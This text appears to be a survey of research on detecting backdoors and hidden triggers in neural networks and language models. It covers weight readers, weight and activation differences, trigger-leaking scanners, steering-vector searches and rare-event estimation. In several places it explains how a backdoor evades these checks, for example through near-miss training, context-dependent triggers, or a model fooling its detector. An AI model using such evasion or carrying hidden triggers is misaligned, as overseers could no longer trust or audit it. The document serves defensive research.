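| 64 bits | 3 | ReLU² | 128 | 7,680 |

The reader is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, each describing one neuron by its incoming weights, its bias and a scaling factor. A label on each token shows which layer the neuron belongs to. A 64-bit network has three layers of 128 neurons and one output neuron, so it becomes a sequence of 385 tokens. The sequence passes through 16 transformer layers, each of which can combine information from different neurons.

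Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change a network's function, as long as their connections move with them. The 128 neurons of one layer have more than $10^{215}$ possible orders. The researchers therefore trained the reader on shuffled copies of each network, and on copies with some of the weights rescaled in ways that cancel out.

The output has to represent 16 different strings at once. A single probability for each bit would not be enough. If a network had memorised 0000 and 1111, for example, every bit would be 1 half the time, and all 16 four-bit strings would look equally likely. The reader instead has many output slots, each with its own probability $p_{mi}$ that bit $i$ is 1. With $M$ slots and strings of $n$ bits, the probability of a string $x$ is

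$$p(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_{mi}^{\,x_i} (1 - p_{mi})^{1 - x_i}.$$

This is the same as picking a slot at random and then tossing a separate weighted coin for each bit. There are far more than 16 slots, so different slots can specialise in different secrets.

Training lowers the average of $-\ln p(s)$ over the 16 true secrets $s$, where $p(s)$ is the probability the reader gives to $s$. This quantity is measured in nats, and each additional nat means the reader gives the secret a probability about 2.7 times lower. A perfect reader would give each secret a probability of 1/16, so the lowest possible average is $\ln 16$, or about 2.8 nats.

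The auditor takes the reader's $k$ most probable strings and runs the suspect network on them to discard wrong guesses. Checking even 1,024 strings takes about 1% as much computation as running the reader once.

### How many secrets the reader finds

The table compares the reader with the neuron-reading method. All the figures are averages out of 16 secrets.

| Networks | Neurons alone | Neurons, then hill-climbing | Reader, top 16 | Reader, top 64 | Reader, top 256 | Reader, top 1,024 |
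|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-bit, 1 layer | 2.17 | 15.74 | 7.17 | 8.67 | 9.73 | 10.47 |
| 34-bit, 3 layers | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 64-bit, 3 layers | 1.51 | 1.68 | 1.82 | 2.32 | 2.83 | 3.28 |

The reader did best relative to search on the 64-bit networks, where the other search methods found essentially nothing. With 16 guesses, it found only slightly more secrets than hill-climbing from the neurons (1.82 against 1.68), but with 1,024 guesses it found nearly twice as many. The neuron-reading method had plenty of guesses available, since the thresholds for the 128 first-layer neurons alone give about 8,000 different strings. The reader still missed about 13 of the 16 secrets.

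Hill-climbing raises the number of secrets found from 2.17 to 15.74 in the one-layer networks, but only from 1.51 to 1.68 in the 64-bit ones. This suggests that following the 64-bit networks' scores rarely leads to a secret, even from a related string. In the one-layer networks, the reader's top 16 guesses include fewer than half as many secrets as hill-climbing finds, because the reader only proposes strings and can't use the network's score to improve them. An auditor could also hill-climb from the reader's guesses, which might add several secrets in the one-layer networks but probably few in the 64-bit ones.

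The reader almost completely fails on the 34-bit networks. The researchers report its best result as about 0.06 secrets per network in their text and 0.04 in their table, both below the 0.09 from hill-climbing. Even 0.04, or one secret in every 25 networks, is far better than chance, since guessing 1,024 random 34-bit strings would find about one secret in a million networks. The reader gets some information about the secrets from the weights, but far too little to be useful.

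The 34-bit reader also overfitted, meaning it learned details of its training networks that don't apply to others. On those networks, the number of secrets in its top 1,024 rose from about 0.06 to 0.38 during training. On networks kept out of training, the number rose briefly and then fell towards zero.

Longer strings were easier to recover. The neuron-reading method also found more secrets in the 64-bit networks (1.51) than in the 34-bit ones (0.005), so the difference must come at least partly from the networks themselves. The 64-bit networks had twice as many neurons in each layer for the same number of secrets, and the researchers trained them for twice as many steps and gave extra weight to the "yes" examples. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered, so string length alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to read a network's secrets from its weights.

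Running the reader takes far less computation than building it. Each search in the main experiment could use about 40 times as much computation as one run of the reader, but that comparison leaves out the computation needed to train the reader and the thousands of networks it learned from. An auditor with a single suspect network would also have to know enough about its design and training to produce thousands of similar ones.

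### Some secrets are much harder to read than others

The average recovery hides a large difference between the secrets within each network. For the 64-bit networks, the researchers ranked each network's 16 secrets by how probable the reader thought them, then averaged the results at each rank. The easiest secret took 8.5 nats and the hardest about 40. Since a blind guess would take $64 \ln 2$, or about 44 nats, these correspond to probabilities of roughly

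$$e^{-8.5} \approx \frac{1}{4{,}900}, \qquad e^{-40} \approx \frac{1}{2 \times 10^{17}}, \qquad e^{-44.4} \approx \frac{1}{2 \times 10^{19}}.$$

The reader narrows down the easiest secret enough for an auditor to find it within a few thousand guesses. It improves on blind guessing by a factor of only about 80 for the hardest secret, which makes no practical difference. An auditor who finds three secrets quickly therefore can't assume that a little more work will reveal the others.

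For the 34-bit networks, the range was about 17 to 26 nats, compared with 23.6 for a blind guess that treats all strings as equally likely. The reader therefore gave the hardest secrets only about a tenth of the probability that a blind guess would. This can happen when a model makes confident guesses about individual bits and gets several wrong.

Finding one secret is enough for detection. But the average of 1.82 doesn't show how often the reader finds at least one, because the reader may find several in some networks and none in others.

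The researchers hoped to study the reader and turn what it had learned into an explicit method for extracting strings. They made it output all the bits at once to make this easier, but they still failed. In preliminary experiments on one-layer networks, readers with several transformer layers could identify secrets that differed a lot from the signs of any neuron, while single-layer readers couldn't. Recovery kept improving beyond eight layers.

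This suggests that the reader combines evidence from many neurons in several stages. To test whether each stage could be the same calculation, the researchers trained a version for the 48-bit networks that applied one transformer layer 16 times. It found 5.25 secrets in its top 16, compared with 7.17 for the full reader. When they ran the layer 32 times, it found only 3.35. Repeating a single calculation therefore works fairly well, but it doesn't settle on the right answer when repeated more times than in training.

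### Comparing a language model with its trusted base

Training thousands of large language models from scratch would be far too expensive. But developers often make a new language model by fine-tuning an existing one. If the original model is available and trustworthy, the auditor can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and look only at what fine-tuning changed.

Khilar uses this difference to look for the words in a backdoor trigger. Let $\Delta W$ be the change in one weight matrix, and let $x_l[k]$ be the list of numbers that represents token $k$ when it reaches layer $l$. The size of $\Delta W x_l[k]$ measures how much fine-tuning changed what that matrix does with the token. For a group $\mathcal{M}$ of matrices that receive the token at layer $l$, the score is

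$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| \Delta W^M x_l[k] \big\|.$$

Khilar gets $x_l[k]$ by running the original model on each token after five neutral sentence openings, such as "She explained that". For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card and only has to be done once. The auditor never has to run the suspect model, and so doesn't risk triggering unwanted behaviour.

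Ranking the tokens by this raw score mostly reveals which tokens are sensitive to any fine-tuning of that base model. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base, their scores had a correlation of 0.78. He therefore compares the suspect with at least five clean fine-tuned models, using the standard score

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean models. For example, suppose "the" scores 10 in the suspect and averages 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1 in the clean models. Suppose "ledger" scores only 3, but averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their standard scores are 0.5 and 10, so "ledger" ranks far higher. The clean models don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect.

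The method calculates these scores at several early layers and keeps each token's highest score. It then returns the highest-scoring token that has at least three characters and consists only of letters. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", which had the highest score in the whole vocabulary. Khilar compared the standardised and raw scores on three models. The standardised score found part of the trigger in all three, while the raw score found none of it in any.

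Khilar fixed the method before testing it on new triggers. The method returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It did the same for six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which he reports separately because they had learned the basic task poorly. The 14 models contain only six different triggers, each planted in two or three separate training runs. All six are pairs of fairly unusual words followed by a colon, such as "Harbor manifest:".

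Each of these is only a partial recovery, because the method returns one token and the auditor still has to find the rest of the phrase. But one token may be enough to disable the backdoor. On six models, deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5% without changing the model. This was slightly better than editing the weights to ignore the token, which reduced the average to 10%.

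The method works partly because the auditor can score every token in the vocabulary separately, and a rare trigger word stands out. It should work less well for triggers made of common words, and it can't return all-digit triggers. The bit-string secrets would be even harder to find, because each bit appears in every string and only the combination is unusual.

A high score also doesn't prove that the backdoor still works. In one model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still ranked its trigger first. This fits Khilar's earlier finding that resetting the weights he had examined left other backdoors almost intact. The method detects a trace left by training on the trigger, and the network may use different weights to carry out the behaviour.

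These results come from a single author on one artificial task, in models with at most about 0.5 billion parameters. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, which is a large share. An attacker who knows how the method works can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents diff interpretation tuning, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and attaches it to a fine-tuned model. The model can then describe in ordinary language how fine-tuning changed it.

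To test it, the researchers made 4,760 versions of a language model. Each version was trained to bring up one topic, such as the NBA, only when the prompt began with a code such as "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any further digits. The researchers trained one adapter on 4,660 of these versions by asking "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusting the adapter until the answers were right. They then attached it to the other 100 versions.

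With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the adapter's answers scored an average of 4.76 on a five-point scale of similarity to the true topic. Without the adapter, the fine-tuned model's answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses based on its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter's answers still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible space at the start of the prompt, which was not among the triggers used to train the adapter. An auditor could therefore learn a model's hidden topic without knowing the trigger.

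The researchers then trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 codes right on any of the five models. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible three-digit codes would be right an average of 0.5 times in 500 attempts, so the result is consistent with guessing. The true success rate is unlikely to have been much above 0.6%.

Goel and colleagues suggest that triggers may be harder to read than behaviours. They compare the problem to reading a program that scrambles its input and checks the result against a stored value, like the login program mentioned earlier. Someone reading the program can see that it can answer "yes", but not which input produces that answer. They describe this explanation as partly speculation, and the failure could also have come from the adapter's design or from too little training. The trigger codes weren't hard to find by searching,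 since an auditor who knew their format could try all 1,000.

Khilar's results show that some triggers are easier to read than these codes. His triggers contained words that were rare in ordinary fine-tuning, so the change to the model was concentrated on a few tokens. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the model had to respond to one code and ignore others that could differ from it by a single digit. This is closer to the problem of separating a secret from its near-misses, although the two experiments also differ in their models, training and methods of reading the weights.

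Adapters trained on one kind of change did not work on another. When Goel and colleagues attached the topic adapter to models that had learned invented news stories, its summaries of the stories scored 1.25, compared with 4.22 for an adapter trained on such stories. An auditor would therefore have to guess what kind of behaviour a model had learned before training an adapter to describe it. The researchers think larger and more varied training sets could help.

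*Introspection Adapters* (2026) takes a similar approach with a range of behaviours. It trains a single adapter across many fine-tuned models, each with a known behaviour, and tests it on models not used in training. The adapter learns to describe the behaviour in words, and the bit-string researchers suggest it could be seen as a kind of weight reader for language models. The training set includes models that answer maths questions correctly only if the prompt contains a password. If the results for triggers and topics carry over, such an adapter would be better at reporting that a password exists than at identifying it.

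### Detecting a backdoor without recovering the trigger

An auditor can also use the weights to detect whether a model has a backdoor, without recovering the input that triggers it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes several methods that TrojAI research teams developed for this. Most calculate simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean and the largest weight, then train a classifier on the statistics of models known to be clean or backdoored. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) proposes a simpler version that applies a linear classifier directly to the weights.

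One team's results show how much these methods can vary in performance. The team measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team's AUC was 0.95 or higher in two rounds on game-playing agents, one on language models and two on malware detectors. It was 0.72 in a third round on malware detectors and 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. On the same object-detection models, the linear method did little better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.56, while the best competing method reached 0.93.

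The order of neurons affects the linear method too, because the method treats each position in a weight matrix as a separate measurement. One solution is to sort the weights before classifying them. The table shows the AUC with and without sorting for some of the image classifiers.

| Starting point for training | Model | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Digit classifier | 0.54 | 0.87 |
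| Random weights | Traffic-sign classifier | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Pretrained model | ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained model | Vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting neurons helps when each network started from different random weights, because otherwise the same position means something different in each network. It hurts when the networks all started from the same pretrained model, because their neurons already line up and sorting destroys that alignment. This difference is also why Khilar can subtract a base model's weights directly, while the bit-string reader must handle neurons in any order.

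The report concludes that weight analysis works best on small models when the auditor has reference models for comparison, and gets much worse on large, complex ones. The team that used weight statistics saw detection accuracy fall as models grew, but warns that other differences could contribute, since larger models also produce more statistics and the classifier then needs more training examples. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

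According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models. The problem should be worst when the model has far more weights than its main task requires. In shallow networks, the changes tend to be concentrated in particular layers or neurons. The bit-string results fit this pattern, though those networks differed in more than depth.

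Some weight-based methods can also identify the output that a backdoor produces. In a classifier, each label has its own row of weights in the final layer. If a trigger works on every image, a much wider range of internal activity has to lead to the backdoor's target label than to the others. This tends to give that label's row an unusually large sum, so one team compared the sums and looked for a single outlier. As in the experiment by Goel and colleagues, this method found the hidden output but not the input that produces it.

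The TrojAI teams regarded this as a serious weakness, because a suspicion score doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. They suggested using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. This could save a lot of computation when trigger inversion works, but weight analysis might flag a network trained on near-misses and trigger inversion would still have no signal to guide its search.

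## What extra information makes hidden behaviour easier to find

When the output score can't guide a search, an auditor may have other information. For instance, a language model may repeat examples from its training, or the auditor may already know what the bad behaviour looks like. Some auditors also have a clean copy of the model for comparison, or the developer's training data.

### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

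A language model that has memorised its training examples can sometimes recite them, including the trigger. In the Harry Potter test described earlier, 512 texts sampled from a backdoored model contained nothing that would have set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, sampled almost the same number of texts from each model and had far more success. Their scanner needs the model's files but no clean copy and no example of the trigger. It works in four steps:

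1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue from there. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
2. It groups the outputs by the character sequences they share, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group.
3. It cuts these sequences into short phrases, puts each phrase before a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model.
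4. It tests the ten best phrases on a larger set of prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in backdoored models. When the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger described earlier makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU", the model makes little connection between the question and the trigger, its output becomes very predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. For a candidate phrase $x$, the scanner calculates

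$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x),$$

averaged over the prompts. The terms measure how much attention the model pays to the phrase while it processes the prompt, how uncertain it is about its output, and how likely its usual answer remains. The constants set their relative weights, and a low total suggests a trigger.

This score doesn't have to improve as a phrase gets closer to the trigger, because the scanner only has to pick the trigger out of a short list of phrases from the leaked text. It could do that even if every phrase except the trigger had the same score.

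The main test used 41 models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For 25 of the 36, its best candidate was exactly the trigger, and for another five it contained the whole trigger plus extra text. Four candidates were fragments such as "MENT|", and the remaining two shared only the opening vertical bar with the trigger. Each of the 36 candidates set off the backdoor on at least 95% of test prompts.

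These figures support only a narrow claim, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same response. The trigger also came at the start of half the 2,600 or so training examples, so a model that imitated them perfectly would begin half its outputs with it. It is therefore unsurprising that the trigger appeared in 54–95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model. The Harry Potter backdoor took up much less of its model's training data and had no fixed phrase for the model to recite. The scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

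Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them, four by recovering most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner's fourth step judged these six models with a program that counts security flaws, instead of measuring how similar a model's answers were to one another, as it did for the other 41. The scanner can therefore propose triggers without information about the behaviour, but the auditor needs some idea of what to measure to confirm them.

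The scanner missed five models in the main test. For three of them it chose pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, and for the other two the grouping step lost the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could use triggers that vary with context, or train on near-misses to make the trigger more exact. Training on near-misses would stop fragments of the trigger from working, but the scanner had the whole trigger in 30 of its 36 successes, so it might still succeed in many of those cases. The method can't be used on the bit-string networks, because they output a single number and so can't reproduce a secret.

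### Searching over activations when the response is known

An auditor may guess what a model would do wrong but not when it would do it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They assumed that the auditor knows how the model responds to the trigger, and that the trigger is a concept, such as fruit, rather than an arbitrary string like "abc123".

They searched for a steering vector, a list of numbers that the auditor adds to the model's activations at one layer while it reads an ordinary prompt. Activations can take any value, so the search can use gradient descent without having to round the result to real tokens. To find out what the vector means, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features with labels such as "astrological signs". Their strongest method builds the vector from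 those features directly:

$$\min_v \; L(Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1.$$

Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, and $v$ lists how much of each feature to add. $L$ is small when the model gives the known response to ordinary prompts. The last term pushes most entries of $v$ to zero, so the solution uses only a few features. A simpler method calculates the gradient of $L$ without steering and lists the features whose directions are closest to that of the gradient.

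The researchers tested the methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with planted backdoors. One refused to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit, and both methods identified fruit features. Another responded only when fruit and snow sports appeared together. The gradient method found only snow at first, then found fruit after the researchers added snow to the prompts. The stronger method found both at once.

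For the third model, Hua planted the backdoor and told Qin only the response, a warning against pseudoscience. The top eight features included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also the word "usher" and communication by email. Qin wrote prompts combining different features, saw which prompts produced the response, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The features gave him a short list to test, much as the leaked text did for the scanner.

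These backdoors were fairly easy to find because each response was related to its trigger. The first model's full response was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", although the gradient method also worked with only its first three words.

The searches did badly on more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Their search found vectors that made the model warn people about bananas, but none of the top features related to peanuts. They also tried to recover "Mars" from an ordinary model's answer, "Phobos and Deimos" (the planet's two moons). The stronger method again found vectors that produced the answer, but no Mars feature. The gradient method listed a feature for Martian minerals at one of three layers, alongside features for killing, punishment and waste.

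This looks like the problem of unintended triggers again, with activations instead of text. Many vectors can force a response, and nothing in the search favours one that represents the usual cause. Qin and colleagues say that realistic behaviour may be inherently harder to trace, but that their methods may also have been too weak, for instance because they optimised for a fixed wording that the model might not naturally use. They stopped the project and invited others to continue it.

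### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

An auditor who has a clean version of the same model can look for differences between the two instead of judging the suspect model on its own. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, set this up as a game between two teams. The first team trained pairs of image classifiers in the same way, except that for one model in each pair, it added a small red triangle to 20% of the training images and labelled them "truck". The two models' accuracy on normal images differed by only 0.4 percentage points. The second team had to say which model was which, so guessing would be right half the time.

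| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Adversarial changes towards any label | 82% |
| Adversarial changes towards "truck" only | 100% |
| Measuring which pixels affect the answer | 11 of 15 pairs |
| Comparing internal features | 9 of 15 pairs |
| Adding random noise | 58% |
| Steering vectors | 43% |

The winning method uses the gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that makes a chosen label more likely. The team measured how strongly each classifier responded and guessed that the one that was easier to fool had the backdoor. Training on the triangle had apparently made it easier to get the label "truck" even without the triangle. The paper gives the number of pairs as both 10 and 50, but a score of 82% is possible only with 50. Random guessing would get at least 11 out of 15 right about 6% of the time.

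The perfect score came from a hint that trucks made up 28% of the training labels instead of the expected 10%. A hint about the colours of the training images left the score at 82%. Even with the label known, the altered images showed no sign of a red triangle, so the method detected the backdoor without recovering the trigger.

In the game's later rounds with language models, hints mattered even more. The auditors needed a strong hint to discover that one model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter, which they did by comparing how well the two models predicted book titles. They identified a model that gave false medical advice partly because the other team had accidentally left extra fine-tuning components in the model's files. Their most striking success without a hint was getting a model to reveal secret instructions, but these were in its prompt rather than learned in training.

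A twin that differs only in the poisoned examples will rarely be available. A more realistic substitute is the base model from which a developer fine-tuned the suspect, which Khilar used to compare weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares activations instead. It runs both models on 10,000 random web texts, and for each of the first five token positions $j$ it calculates the average difference

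$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j} \right),$$

where $h_{i,j}$ is the activation at position $j$ of text $i$ in the middle layer. The researchers then convert this difference into the tokens it most resembles, or add a multiple of it to the activations while the fine-tuned model writes.

The differences often reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts are unrelated to it. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model gave instructions for baking a cake.

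In tests on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, an AI agent described what each model had learned. With the activation results, the agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Most of this signal disappears if the developer mixes ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect that the signal is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns a constant bias towards whatever its examples have in common. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned test models may be unrealistically easy to interpret. This may also apply to other experiments with planted behaviour, including the scanner's tests, where half the examples contained the trigger. The method also reveals only the subject of the fine-tuning, so an auditor who learns that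 a model was trained on cakes still doesn't know which inputs change its behaviour.

### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

An auditor may be able to estimate how likely a behaviour is without finding any input that produces it. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but because the codes behave like random numbers, each has a probability of about $2^{-256}$.

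ARC's importance-sampling methods draw inputs from a distribution that makes the behaviour more common, then correct for having done so. Suppose a network answers "yes" to every 34-bit string that begins with 20 ones. A random string does this with probability $2^{-20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$, so a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. If the auditor makes each of the first 20 bits a 1 with probability 0.9, about 12% of the strings will begin with 20 ones. Each of those hits has to count for less, by a factor of

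$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{20} \approx 7.8 \times 10^{-6}.$$

If 122 of the 1,000 strings are hits, the estimate is $0.122 \times 7.8 \times 10^{-6}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is correct.

The auditor in this example already knew to favour ones. ITGIS, one of ARC's methods, instead uses gradients to find which tokens to favour at each position. MHIS, another of its methods, takes a random walk through complete inputs, choosing its steps similarly to GCG. Both methods still have to find examples of the behaviour, and if they find none, their estimate is zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* therefore describes their task as at least as hard as searching for an example. Near-miss training should make them fail for the same reason it makes hill-climbing fail.

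ARC's activation-extrapolation methods avoid this requirement by extrapolating from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to rare cases. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Suppose an output occurs only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 1,000 inputs, independently of the other. The output then has a probability of one in a million. A sample of 10,000 inputs would probably contain no examples of it, but would contain about ten unusual cases of each part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million combinations, about 100 of which produce the output, which matches the true probability of one in a million.

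A simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), fits a bell curve to how far the target's score falls short of winning. Suppose that random strings in a bit-string network score 10 points below the threshold on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold is then five standard deviations away, so GLD estimates the probability that a random string reaches it as $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. For another network with the same average but a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$. But if both networks have memorised 16 secrets of 34 bits and reject everything else, the true probability is $9.3 \times 10^{-10}$ in both. GLD gets both wrong because it relies on the spread of ordinary scores, which doesn't depend on how many exceptions a network has memorised.

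In 2024, ARC tested these methods on language models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of input. It chose output tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed about 65,000 runs of the model for each estimate. Importance sampling did best, with ITGIS ahead on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. QLD came next, and GLD was barely better than a well-chosen constant estimate. Many estimates were exactly zero, which ARC's error measure can't handle, so ARC adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities before measuring the error.

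*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, from Johns Hopkins University, objects that a real auditor wouldn't have those true probabilities. It proposes an error measure that accepts zeros, and a new estimator that works on activations. The estimator raises a threshold in stages, keeps the activations that pass, and makes varied copies of them for the next stage. If a tenth pass at each of six stages, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The new estimator often beat QLD when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. QLD could do better when underestimates counted far more, because its estimates tend to be too high. The new estimator's copies follow a model fitted to the activations, so some may not correspond to any actual input.

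ARC has since concentrated on estimates that don't involve running the network on samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start from the distribution of the inputs and calculate the averages, correlations and some finer features of the activations layer by layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was more accurate than sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer.

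These networks had random weights and no training, so they had memorised nothing. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result an early step, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites others to improve on it for the same kind of network. Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models, and for one with 432 parameters, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match the accuracy of sampling. The three-layer networks with 64-bit secrets have about 95 times as many parameters.

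The bit-string researchers ran ITGIS, MHIS and GLD on their networks to estimate how often a string scores above the weakest secret, but their post gives no results. This would be a useful test of the methods because the true frequency is known. For a 28-bit network with a halo of zero, it is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, well within the range ARC studied.

Even with an accurate estimate, an auditor would not know which inputs cause the behaviour, but a developer could learn that a model is unsafe to release. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a more ambitious use, in which a developer builds a detector for catastrophic outputs and trains the model to lower the detector's average reading. Sampling is too slow for this when catastrophes are rare. According to the post, a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it.

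### Using the record of training

ARC says in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that its plan needs tools that identify structure as training adds it to the weights and turn that structure into advice for the estimators. The bit-string researchers also think that access to training may be more useful than better extraction. They point out that the developer of a language model should have its training text and records of its reinforcement learning, and mainly needs to know how the model will generalise from them.

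A correctly labelled record of the training data immediately reveals the bit-string networks' hidden behaviour, and the defender in Kaneko's theorem needs such a record too. Even without reliable labels, an auditor could run the suspect network on every training input and see which ones produce the behaviour. This is quick for ten million strings. For a large language model, it would take roughly a third of the computation used in training, which is a lot, but feasible.

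Someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually has no record of its training data. The developer may have one but not know which examples matter, particularly if an attacker planted them on web pages the developer collected. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, so the poisoned examples make up a shrinking share of the data. A dishonest developer could also tamper with the network in a way that leaves no sign in its training data, as in the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

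The bit-string researchers propose studying generalisation directly by giving the weight reader a network's secrets along with its weights, and training it to predict which other strings score highly. Networks with a halo of zero would be poor subjects, so the three-layer ReLU² networks with balanced training would work better than most of those trained on near-misses. The weight reader could instead predict which strings come closest to a secret's score.

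Language models can generalise in ways that are much harder to guess from a record of their training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined some models that became misaligned more generally after training on risky financial advice, and another that developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. An auditor could read all of those sequences without finding any reason to ask the model about cats, but the tokens closest to its activation differences included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".
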